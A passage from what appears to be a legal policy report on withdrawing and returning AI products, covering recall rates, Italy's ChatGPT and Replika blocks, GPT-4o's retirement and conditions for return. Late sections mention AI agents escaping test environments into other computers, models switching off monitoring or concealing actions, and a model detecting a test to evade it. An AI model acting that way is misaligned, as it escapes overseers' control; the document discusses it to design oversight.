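| Block a territory | The provider, or internet companies if it refuses | Hours to days | Access through VPNs |
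| Exclude minors | The provider, often with an age-checking firm | Weeks | Accounts of children who pass as adults |
| Remove an app from stores | Apple and Google, or the developer | Hours to days | Installed copies and the website |
| Disable a function in a car or medical device | The manufacturer, and sometimes the owner | Days to months | Machines that never connect |
| Stop distributing weights | Every repository and host | Hours for one page | Every copy already downloaded |

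### Weights that the public already has

The developer of an open-weight model cannot reach the copies that people have downloaded, and it is easy to make more. The size of a file of weights in bytes is roughly

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes. It fits on a cheap memory stick and downloads in about 47 minutes over an ordinary 100-megabit connection.

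Taking down a popular model's original page therefore achieves little. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from the model repository Hugging Face, and other users put copies back on the same site. A repository can automatically reject files identical to a banned one, but compressing the model or training it a little further produces a different file. Zhu and colleagues' weight-comparison test could catch more of these variants if the repository ran it on every upload.

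A court can do more about the companies that run the model for others. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even after compression, far more than a home computer has, so most people would use it through a hosting company. Orders against a handful of hosts could cut off nearly all its casual users. Such orders work much less well against small image generators, which can make fake nudes on a gaming PC.

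An order against the developer does not usually bind an independent repository or host, so the claimant may need a separate order or a statute that covers them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) already does similar work on a large scale. In 2025 it sent more than 88,250 notices asking for the removal of recalled or illegal products from online marketplaces, roughly 50% more than the year before. A regulator could monitor the main model repositories in the same way, though it would have to continue for as long as people wanted the model.

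The developer still controls later versions of the model. A judge can stop it from releasing the next set of weights until it has fixed the problem, and such an order becomes more useful as users move on from the old model. The judge should avoid announcing a takedown weeks ahead, because anyone who wants the weights would download them before the deadline.

### How many products a recall reaches

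The maker of a faulty toaster has to find its customers and persuade them to act, and most customers don't act. CPSC staff analysed 865 closed cases from 2013 to 2016. Companies had corrected about 65% of the affected products, but that figure includes stock in warehouses and shops. For products consumers already had, the rate was about 6%, according to CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018* (2018). It ranged from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more.

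These rates understate how many people a recall protects, since they leave out anyone who threw the product away or began using it more carefully. They can also overstate it, because the agency counts people who request a repair kit without knowing whether they install it. Reporting is also incomplete. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Consumer Product Safety Commission* found that only 61% of firms had filed their monthly progress reports more than three-quarters of the time.

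The campaign group Kids In Danger reports a higher figure for children's products. For recalls announced in 2022, companies recovered 22% of the products that consumers had, according to the group's *Recall Reality* (2024). But the group asked for records of 96 recalls and got complete ones for only 34. Companies had blocked the release of data on some of the largest recalls, including one of 2.2 million baby rockers, so the true rate could be quite different.

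Car recalls do much better, partly because the manufacturer can trace the owners. About 61% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled from 2010 to 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The rate was about 67% when owners learned within 60 days that a repair was available, and about 45% when they learned after more than a year. So a company will probably reach more people if it can offer a fix along with the warning.

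Persistent outreach to owners also helps. Manufacturers have repaired almost 80% of vehicles with Takata airbags, which have killed 27 people in the US, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024). They contacted owners at least monthly and offered some of them loan cars or repairs at home.

Remote updates come closest to a complete recall. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 includes five large recalls that Tesla carried out by wireless update, including one for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving Beta. They covered about 1.87 million cars, and Tesla had fixed 98.6% of them after eight quarters. Two smaller Tesla recalls that needed a workshop visit reached 85%.

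| Recall | Share fixed | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products in owners' hands, 2013–2016 | 6% | When the case closed |
| Cars and other light vehicles, 2010–2022 | 61% | Fifth quarter |
| Light vehicles, where the oldest was 10 or more years old, 2018–2022 | 34% | Fifth quarter |
| Light vehicles, where the oldest was 3 years old or less, 2018–2022 | 84% | Fifth quarter |
| Two Tesla recalls with a workshop visit | 85% | Eighth quarter |
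| Five Tesla recalls by remote update | 98.6% | Eighth quarter |

NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because parts shortages delay some repairs. The warning is fair, but avoiding such shortages is one advantage of a software fix. The age of the cars matters more, since most of these Teslas were fairly new. The rates for young vehicles and for Tesla's own workshop recalls are therefore better comparisons than the overall 61%. By either comparison, remote updates left about a tenth as many cars unrepaired.

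Even so, about 26,000 cars had not received their update after two years. Installing an update also doesn't prove that it works. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a different Tesla recall, which covered the Autopilot driver-assistance system, after crashes involving cars that had received the new software.

### What Italy's ChatGPT block did to programmers

When a provider switches off a hosted model, every user loses access at once, including those who were using it safely. The best evidence on how this affects people's work comes from Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared 1,786 programmers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, where ChatGPT stayed available. They used public activity records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

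Their method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (Austria and France after − Austria and France before)

The main measure was whether a programmer published a "release", a finished version of some software, on a given day. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% normally did so. On the first two working days of the block, the rate in Italy fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other countries. Over the next three working days in the study, the difference was small and statistically insignificant.

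Kreitmeir and Raschky overstate this result when they describe it as a 50% fall in output. They found no significant change in three broader measures of activity, or in any measure for programmers who listed no organisation. The estimate is also imprecise because releases are rare, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. The block probably delayed some finished work, since activities ChatGPT can't help with did not change, but the size of the delay is uncertain.

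Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 scale of search interest on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time setting up these tools and then went back to normal. That is plausible, but the data covers whole countries, so it cannot show that the same programmers did both.

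Some users may have switched to another product. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up study, notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the block. The Italian results therefore measure the effect of losing one AI tool and provide little evidence about the effect of losing all of them.

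ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time. Companies now give AI agents whole tasks and build models into their own products, so a sudden block would probably do more damage today, even though users have more alternatives. A judge should also assume that some users will get around a territorial block. Such evasion matters less if the order protects adults' privacy, since those users have chosen the risk, and more if it is meant to stop users from harming others.

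### Users who lost a companion

Programmers could switch from ChatGPT to another product within days, but people who use a chatbot as a friend or partner may not see another chatbot as a replacement.

In February 2023, after an Italian order over risks to minors, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Chatbots that had returned their users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak, and moderators there posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

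De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 Replika users for *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. On average, users felt closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. The researchers also compared forum posts from before and after the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), citing their work, reports that the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

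That is a fivefold increase, but it still amounts to fewer than one post in 150. Posts can't establish whether a user had a diagnosable condition, and unhappy users have more reason to post. The survey recruited from Replika forums, where the most attached users tend to gather. Still, the timing of the sudden jump suggests that the change itself upset people. This makes the study stronger than most earlier research on companion apps, which could not rule out that people with existing problems were more likely to use them.

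De Freitas and colleagues think users reacted so strongly because they felt their original companion was gone, even though the app still worked. If so, a technically better replacement would not have helped much. About seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version. The company had also caused some of the trouble itself by taking a feature away from adults in other countries, which the order did not require.

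The retirement of GPT-4o shows that users can become similarly attached to a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI first removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, with about two weeks' notice. Wu analysed 61,846 posts on X from the campaign to keep the model. Users wrote about relationships they had built over months, but also questioned whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had handled the decision fairly.

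*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) traces the backlash to users' dependence on the model, which some had built into their work and others saw as a unique companion. Denying users a choice turned private complaints into a protest. This suggests that a company can reduce users' anger, though perhaps not their grief, by warning them and explaining its reasons.

Both studies look at people who protested publicly, so neither can show how many users suffered or how badly. No study appears to have measured users' mental health before and after the retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also disputes the campaigners' description of the newer models as "cold". It compared generations of GPT models using clinical criteria and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

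The same paper mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A judge therefore can't treat an outcry as proof that the product was good for its users, because the outcry may partly reflect the dependence that led to the order. But the users' distress is real either way, and ignoring it could cause the kind of crisis the order is meant to prevent.

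### Winding a product down

Software companies normally warn developers and suggest a replacement before they remove an API. A court can follow the same practice, but the dangerous product keeps running during the notice period.

Providers of hosted models can notify users more easily than most manufacturers can, because they can show a message to everyone who logs in. Recalls work best when the company contacts buyers directly, according to the *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018). But notice is a mistake if the danger comes from the users themselves, because someone who wants a chatbot's help to attack a power company would work faster after learning that it will be withdrawn.

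When a product harms its own users, deciding how much notice to give before closing it means comparing the harm it does while it runs with the harm of closing it suddenly. Suppose a companion chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors (these figures and those that follow are invented). While it runs, it contributes to one serious crisis a day in each group. Closing it without warning would cause 50 crises among adults and 10 among minors, and two weeks' notice would halve both numbers.

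| Hypothetical plan | Crises caused by closing | Crises during the extra two weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close for everyone at once | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Two weeks' notice for everyone | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Close for minors at once, two weeks' notice for adults | 35 | 14 | 49 |

Notice is worth giving to a group if

crises it prevents > crises per day of continued use × days of notice

Among adults, notice would prevent 25 crises and allow 14, so it helps. Among minors it would prevent only 5 and allow 14, so it would do more harm than good. The result depends on the figures used. If continued use caused two crises a day among adults instead of one, closing the product immediately for everyone would be best. The calculation also treats all crises as equally serious, which would be wrong if the product was causing deaths and closing it would mostly cause distress.

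Nobody has published figures like these for a real chatbot. The provider can best estimate them, because it can count conversations about suicide and see how they change when the service fails for a day. A judge considering a wind-down period should ask for that data first.

The provider can reduce the harm during the notice period by closing sign-ups, turning off the most dangerous features and limiting daily use, as Character.AI did for minors. Lowering the limit gradually also lets users get used to spending less time with the chatbot. The order should set the final date, or the provider will have a reason to keep asking for extensions.

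Without delaying the shutdown of the model, the provider can keep old conversations readable so users can download them over the next few months. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for two years may want to keep the conversations as they would keep letters. The export should leave out illegal images, and the provider should keep anything a court needs as evidence. A user might load the file into another chatbot with weaker safeguards and recreate the companion there, but that is a poor reason to withhold people's own words from them.

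Crisis referral also costs little. Replika's users had to rely on volunteer moderators for hotline numbers. A court can require the company to include a local crisis service's number in its closing message and to pay for trained staff to answer replies during the first weeks. Users who have recently mentioned suicide should get a more personal message, but the company should not pass their names to anyone without a strong reason.

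Exemptions are harder to design because almost every business will call its use critical. A clinic that uses the model to turn doctors' dictation into notes could reasonably ask for a few more weeks, since a rushed change could put errors into patients' records. Exempting the clinic adds almost no risk if the order concerns the model's conversations with teenagers, because they don't use the dictation system. But if the model leaks data, the clinic should be among the first to lose it. An exemption should name the customer and the task, and expire on a fixed date.

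Returning to an earlier version can spare most users any interruption. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people. This works when a recent change caused the problem and the provider has kept the older version. Otherwise, the older model may have the same fault, or security holes that the provider has since closed. Replika's users got their old companions back along with the feature the company had removed. That fallback would have been acceptable only if the company had first made sure none of those users were children.

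## Setting the conditions for return

A condition for return is a requirement the company must meet before it may offer the withdrawn product again. If the condition is too weak, the product comes back with the same fault, and if nobody can meet it, a temporary order becomes a permanent ban.

Few AI products have been withdrawn and later returned to the market. Most of those that have were subject to privacy orders, so the conditions for their return focus on privacy.

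### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users other users' chat titles and could have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, produced false information about people and did nothing to keep out children under 13.

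At first OpenAI had little guidance on how to get the block lifted. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that it would last until the company respected privacy law, and lawyers could dispute for years whether it had done so. OpenAI and the authority met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine conditions. The authority would suspend the block from the day OpenAI met the first seven.

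| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice about the use of personal data in training | 30 April | Published one |
| Let people object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put a form online |
| Let people correct false information about them, or have their data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
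| Show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Added links to the sign-up, log-in and home pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users keep their chats out of training | 30 April | Put a form online |
| Add an age gate that excludes minors by the age they state | 30 April | Blocked users who gave an age under 13, and asked older minors to confirm a parent's consent |
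| Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose a supplier in September |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first |

OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT came back that day, 29 days after the order. The order required a written account of what the company had done, but no inspection first. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions the more visible privacy policy and the new opt-out form. Two of the other measures look weaker, because OpenAI had not worked out how to correct false answers and a 12-year-old could pass the age gate by entering an earlier birth year.

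OpenAI did worse on the conditions it could meet after ChatGPT's return, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The authority objected strongly to the media campaign because OpenAI had not cleared it first, and in June it called the company's plans for newspapers and television below expectations. OpenAI chose the firm Yoti for age verification on 29 September, one day before the system was due to be running. One of Yoti's methods estimates a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. This method would easily tell a child from a 30-year-old but would often misjudge users close to 13.

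Once its product is back on sale, a company has less reason to meet any remaining conditions quickly. A regulator should therefore require the company to meet the most important conditions before the product returns, even if that keeps it off the market for longer.

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for the inadequate campaign, and ordered a new six-month one. Rome's civil court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Italian authority had lost its competence in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's base in the EU, and should then have passed the case to Ireland. The judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal.

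The court never considered whether OpenAI had obeyed data-protection law, according to the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whom PPC Land cites. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the authority has also removed the 2024 decision from its website. So no court has assessed the conditions for the best-known return of an AI product.

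Under the ruling, any national authority can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, which means another emergency block is possible. The GDPR limits these measures to three months, so an authority that is not the company's lead regulator would need to set conditions the company can meet in that time, or hand the matter over.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The Italian authority blocked Replika on 2 February 2023 and suspended the ban 140 days later, on 22 June. Its terms again centred on privacy notices and an age gate. Luka, which makes the app, also had to add a waiting period so that a child the gate had turned away could not immediately try again with an earlier date of birth.

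In April 2025, nearly two years after making an age gate a condition for return, the authority fined Luka €5 million. Luka had built the gate, but the authority found in technical checks that it was still deficient in several respects, and it did not reliably keep children out.

DeepSeek removed its chatbot app from South Korean app stores on 15 February 2025 at the suggestion of the country's privacy regulator, which never formally banned the chatbot. DeepSeek put the app back on 28 April, 72 days later. In the meantime, the regulator inspected the service and found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts without their consent to a company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It told DeepSeek to have those prompts deleted. DeepSeek also published a Korean privacy policy, let users opt out of training and added an age check.

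That inspection found a problem that DeepSeek had not disclosed to its users, and that the regulator would probably have missed if it had only read the company's account. The regulator could also take its time, because existing users kept their access throughout.

### Cruise's driverless cars

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, never got its permits back. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

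California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and passenger service on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. The department gave Cruise a list of steps for applying to have the permits restored. It set no date for restoring them and said it would not approve an application until Cruise had met its requirements.

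Cruise repaired the software fairly quickly, recalling 950 cars in November to change how they behaved after a crash like this one. Regaining the regulator's trust took longer. A year after the accident, Cruise had only a few cars back on California's roads, all with safety drivers, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The department was right to treat honesty as a safety matter, because it relied on the company's own reports to know how the cars behaved. But it is hard to tell when a company has become honest, so a condition requiring honesty needs to name an observable action, such as handing over all recordings of a crash within a day.

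### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The shortest withdrawal was the one the US Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. The department also ended it, and no court ordered either step.

The 12 June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to identify them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

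On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, including for "deemed" exports, in which a foreigner is given access inside the United States. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 on the platforms it controls, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

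The known fix is a classifier Anthropic trained to block the technique that had worried the government. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published the full terms of the return. It is unclear how often the classifier had to succeed, whether anyone else tested it, and what would bring the licence requirement back.

During the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Nineteen days is very fast for a safety repair, and there may be good reasons to keep the details of a jailbreak secret. The pass mark and the tester's name are much less sensitive, and without them the next company to receive such an order cannot tell what would be enough to get the order lifted.

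### An airliner and a breathing machine

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have set much more demanding conditions. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor had made the flight software push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set no date for the aircraft's return. When Boeing kept predicting a return by the end of 2019, the agency's head told the company its schedule was unrealistic.

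The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, 616 days after grounding it. Boeing had rewritten the flight-control software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they showed the nose too high, and FAA pilots had flown the modified aircraft. Airlines then had to install the software, move some wiring, train their pilots in simulators and test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers again. The FAA also inspected newly built aircraft itself, which it had previously left partly to Boeing's staff. Other countries made their own decisions. Europe's regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021, while airlines in China did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

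Even these conditions covered only the faults that investigators had found. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft and let them fly again within three weeks, after inspections. But it barred Boeing from increasing production until the company improved its quality control.

In 2021 Philips Respironics began recalling millions of breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea because foam inside them could break down into particles that users might inhale. A consent decree of April 2024 stopped the company from selling new sleep machines in the United States until it had corrected its manufacturing controls. It could still service existing machines and supply masks and parts. Sales could resume only after outside experts had reviewed the company's systems and the FDA was satisfied,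 and the decree set no date for this.

Replacing the foam would have repaired the machines, but the decree required more than that because the FDA also wanted to know why the company had not dealt with the foam earlier and whether it would catch the next fault.

| Case | Main conditions | Who checked | Time until return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Notices, opt-outs and an age gate | The privacy authority, from OpenAI's letter | 29 days |
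| Replika in Italy | Notices and an age gate | The privacy authority | 140 days |
| DeepSeek app in South Korea | Privacy policy, lawful data transfers, deletion of prompts | The privacy regulator, by inspection | 72 days, for new downloads |
| Cruise in California | Steps set by the state, including safety information | Department of Motor Vehicles | Never |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A classifier against one technique; full terms undisclosed | Apparently the Commerce Department | 19 days |
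| Boeing 737 MAX | New software, flight tests, pilot training | FAA | 616 days in the US |
| Philips sleep machines | Better manufacturing controls, recall plan | Outside experts, then the FDA | No fixed date |

### Five kinds of condition

The conditions in these cases fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Example | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and notices | A privacy policy | Read it | Whether anything else changed |
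| Working features | An age gate or an opt-out form | Try to use it, and to get past it | What the product does after that |
| Measured behaviour | An aircraft that stays level when a sensor fails | Test it repeatedly under realistic conditions | Faults that nobody thought to test |
| Company processes | A system for investigating complaints | Inspect records and question staff | Whether the current product is safe |
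| Deletion | Prompts that the company sent abroad unlawfully | Inspect storage, or rely on a sworn statement | Hidden copies |

All nine conditions in the Italian ChatGPT order required documents or features, if the age-verification plan counts as a document meant to lead to a feature. The Replika terms were mostly the same, and South Korea added a deletion requirement. Among the completed returns, only the Anthropic case seems to have depended on how a model would respond to dangerous requests, and the standard it had to meet is not public. Rite Aid's order set detailed conditions on measured behaviour, but the company never used them.

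Regulators favor documents because an official can check one in an afternoon, and two officials will usually agree on whether it exists. A published notice also stays the same until someone edits it. A chatbot's answers vary much more, so one good answer is weak evidence that the others will be good.

But publishing a privacy notice does not change ChatGPT's replies. It could have met all the Italian conditions and still told a teenager how to hide an eating disorder. Even the complaint that it made up facts about people led only to a form for reporting errors. These limits were partly unavoidable, since a privacy authority can correct only breaches of privacy law, and the proper remedy for a missing notice is to publish one. It would be a mistake, though, to treat ChatGPT's return as a finding that its answers were safe.

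A product can also have a required feature that does not work. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media said that some of that version's protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). An order that required "a version for teenagers" would have let the chatbot return in August. Common Sense Media wanted OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. That is a condition on the product's behaviour, though a vague one.

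A good order usually needs more than one kind of condition. For a chatbot that has encouraged self-harm, return should depend mainly on its measured behaviour, and process conditions can cover the next version, which nobody can test yet.

### A date or a repair

A judge can make a ban end on a fixed date or when the company proves that it has repaired the product. A fixed date is simpler because nobody has to run a test. It makes sense as a punishment, or when an agency needs a few weeks to investigate. Rite Aid's five-year ban combined the two, since the company would still have had to meet testing conditions after the five years ended.

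A fixed return date does not show that a product is safe. If a judge bans a chatbot for six months and the company does no work on it, the chatbot will come back with the same fault. If the company repairs it in a week, users will go without it for nearly six months unnecessarily.

Proof of repair fits the purpose better, but it lets the regulator delay. In Cruise's case, the department had no deadline for its decision. The order should set one. For example, it could require a tester to report within 30 days of the company's request and the judge to hold a hearing within another 14 days. The company would control when the process starts, and nobody could keep a repaired product off the market by ignoring the request.

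### How sure the judge should be

When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof determines whether a withdrawn product returns. An untested product can return if the claimant must prove that it is still dangerous, but not if the company must prove that the repair works. Once a court has found a serious danger, it is fairer to put the burden on the company, which has the model, the logs and the engineers. The argument is weaker before trial, because nobody has yet proved that the company did anything wrong.

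The judge must also decide how convincing the proof has to be. Suppose p is the probability that the repair has failed, H is the monthly harm from a product that returns unrepaired, and B is the monthly benefit that users lose while a repaired product stays away. Letting it return does more good than harm if

p × H < (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p < B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose the harm from returning the product after a failed repair would equal the benefit from returning it after a successful one. The court should then allow the product back once the repair is more likely than not to have worked, which is the usual standard of proof in civil cases. If the harm would be 19 times the benefit, the chance that the repair failed must be below 5%. A court that applied the usual civil standard to a product that could kill people would therefore allow it back too soon.

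Like Posner's formula for interim orders, this one depends on figures that both sides will dispute, but it requires them to state their estimates. It also shows why the same standard should not apply to every feature. An image generator's cartoon filter and its photo-editing tool may have the same chance of failing, but a failure of the photo tool does far more damage.

### Returning in stages

A withdrawn product can return in stages. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, for testing them without one and for carrying the public. When the state suspended Cruise's two driverless permits, it let the company keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. Cruise could therefore collect evidence on real roads while a human was ready to brake.

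No staged process exists for returning a withdrawn chatbot to the market, so a judge would have to write one. A companion app might return first for paid adult testers, then for a small share of adult users, then for all adults, and for teenagers only after a separate test. The order should specify the conditions for moving the product to the next stage and for returning it to an earlier one.

Restoring access for 1% of ordinary users is useful mainly because it provides evidence about rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 2,000 conversations would have about a 2% chance of finding one. If 10,000 users each held five conversations a day for two weeks, about seven of their 700,000 conversations would contain a dangerous answer. Limiting the number of users does not by itself justify a lower standard of proof, because it reduces the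 harm and the benefit in the same proportion.

Those seven answers reach real people, which may be acceptable if they are wrong about tax, but not if they tell someone how to end their life. For the most serious harms, the early stages should use volunteers who know about the risk, and staff should watch the conversations and be able to step in. The order should also require the company to search for failures and report them, because a stage is useless if nobody looks for them.

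Returning a product first to safer users or for safer uses can justify a lower standard, because the restriction reduces harm more than it reduces benefit. The Philips decree similarly let the company keep supplying parts to patients who already depended on its machines. A withdrawn chatbot could return as a tool for searching legal documents long before it returned as a companion.

### Who pays

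The company should normally pay for the repair and the checks. FDA consent decrees usually make the company pay for its own outside experts and for the agency's inspections. Otherwise, the taxpayer or the injured party must pay, as Offlimits does whenever it tests Grok.

A tester who wants more business from the company has a reason to be lenient. The court can reduce that risk by choosing the tester, setting the fee in advance and making the company pay it whatever the result. Testing may also cost a start-up with 10,000 users as much as it costs OpenAI, and a large company could welcome the expense as a barrier to competitors. A judge could let a small company bring its product back with fewer features, which would leave less to test.

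### When nobody can meet the condition

Some conditions turn out to be impossible to meet. Italy's order sensibly allowed for this in its rule on false information, which required OpenAI to let people correct the information or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. OpenAI had no complete method for correction in April 2023, but the option of erasure meant that ChatGPT did not have to stay offline for that reason.

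If an order has no such alternative, the regulator may quietly accept less than it asked for, which teaches other companies not to take conditions seriously, or the product may stay withdrawn indefinitely, although the judge justified only a temporary order. A review date helps with both problems. If no company can meet the condition after, say, six months, the parties should return to court and argue about whether to relax the condition, narrow the product or ban it permanently.

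A permanent ban may be right for some products. But a judge who expects that nobody can meet a condition for return should call the order a ban and require the evidence needed to justify one.

### "Prove the model is aligned"

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands in the states' lawsuits would restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. This is a condition for starting development, but it raises the same questions as a condition for return. Florida's motion is a little more specific about who decides, asking for "third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

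There is no agreed way to measure alignment. People disagree deeply about assisted dying and the treatment of animals, so no model can match everyone's values. Alignment can be defined more narrowly as doing what the model's developers and users intend and not deceiving them. That is closer to being testable, but a test can cover only the situations its designers thought of, and a self-improving model might help build a successor that behaves differently.

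The condition is also circular, because OpenAI would have to demonstrate alignment before developing the model, and the model cannot be tested until it exists. With no alternative and no review date, the order would probably amount to a permanent ban.

The states can reasonably reply that the difficulty of testing a medicine does not entitle a drug company to sell it untested, and that if self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe, the public should not bear the risk just because proof is hard to produce. In the formula above, a very large H requires a very small p. But a drug trial has a defined outcome, such as five-year survival, and the company knows before it starts what result it needs. The states' condition specifies neither the outcome to measure nor the result required. If the states want a ban on self-improving models, they should ask for one openly, and a legislature would be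 better placed than eight separate state judges to decide on it.

A judge who wanted a condition that OpenAI could meet might write something like this:

1. These terms cover any training run in which an AI system changes the code, data or tests used to build its successor and no person approves each change.
2. Before the run, a tester whom the court appoints and OpenAI pays will spend 30 days trying to get OpenAI's strongest existing model out of the training environment. If it gets out, OpenAI must repair the gap and repeat the test.
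3. The run may use at most twice the computing power of the largest run that has already passed. OpenAI must then stop and let the tester examine the new model before going further.
4. OpenAI must record every attempt by a model to leave the environment, switch off monitoring or conceal what it has done, and report each one to the tester within 72 hours.
5. If OpenAI has not passed within 12 months, the parties will return to court to decide whether to change these terms or prohibit such runs.

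These terms cover both measured behaviour and company processes, and the limit on computing power means the return happens in stages. They avoid the circular demand because each test uses a model that already exists. They address a problem that OpenAI's agents have already caused, which is getting out of test environments and into other people's computers. They do not address the larger problem of showing that a model has good values.

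The judge would still have to define "conceal" with examples and choose the first permitted run size, since nothing would have passed yet. Clause 2 also depends heavily on the tester's skill. A model that can detect a test might stay inside the environment for all 30 days, then leave it during the real run.

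## Testing whether the conditions are met

A company that wants to put its product back on the market has to show that it has met the conditions, some of which are much easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm that a chatbot has a privacy notice, but checking that it almost never encourages self-harm takes thousands of conversations.

### Notices, features and company procedures

A tester can check notices and features from an ordinary account without the company's help, but cannot see from outside what the company does with a request after receiving it. For example, a website may confirm that a user has opted out of training, and the company may still train on their chats. To check for this, the tester has to opt out from several test accounts and look for those accounts in the company's training records.

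A similar method works for procedures. Suppose an order requires the company to answer every complaint about self-harm within a day. The tester can send mock complaints through the public form, without telling the staff which ones are mock. If the company answers 59 in a row on time, the tester can be 95% confident that it answers at least 95% of such complaints on time, because a company with a lower rate would answer all 59 on time less than one time in 20. Mock complaints can't detect incidents that the company discovers itself and keeps quiet about, so the tester also needs internal records and interviews with staff.

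### Age checks

How well an order keeps minors out depends on how reliably the company can recognise them. Estimating age from a selfie works better than asking for a date of birth, but it is still imprecise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such systems in 2024 and found an average error of 3.1 years on visa photographs, down from 4.3 years a decade earlier. In a 2025 trial for the Australian government, face scans estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in only 85% of cases, according to the broadcaster ABC.

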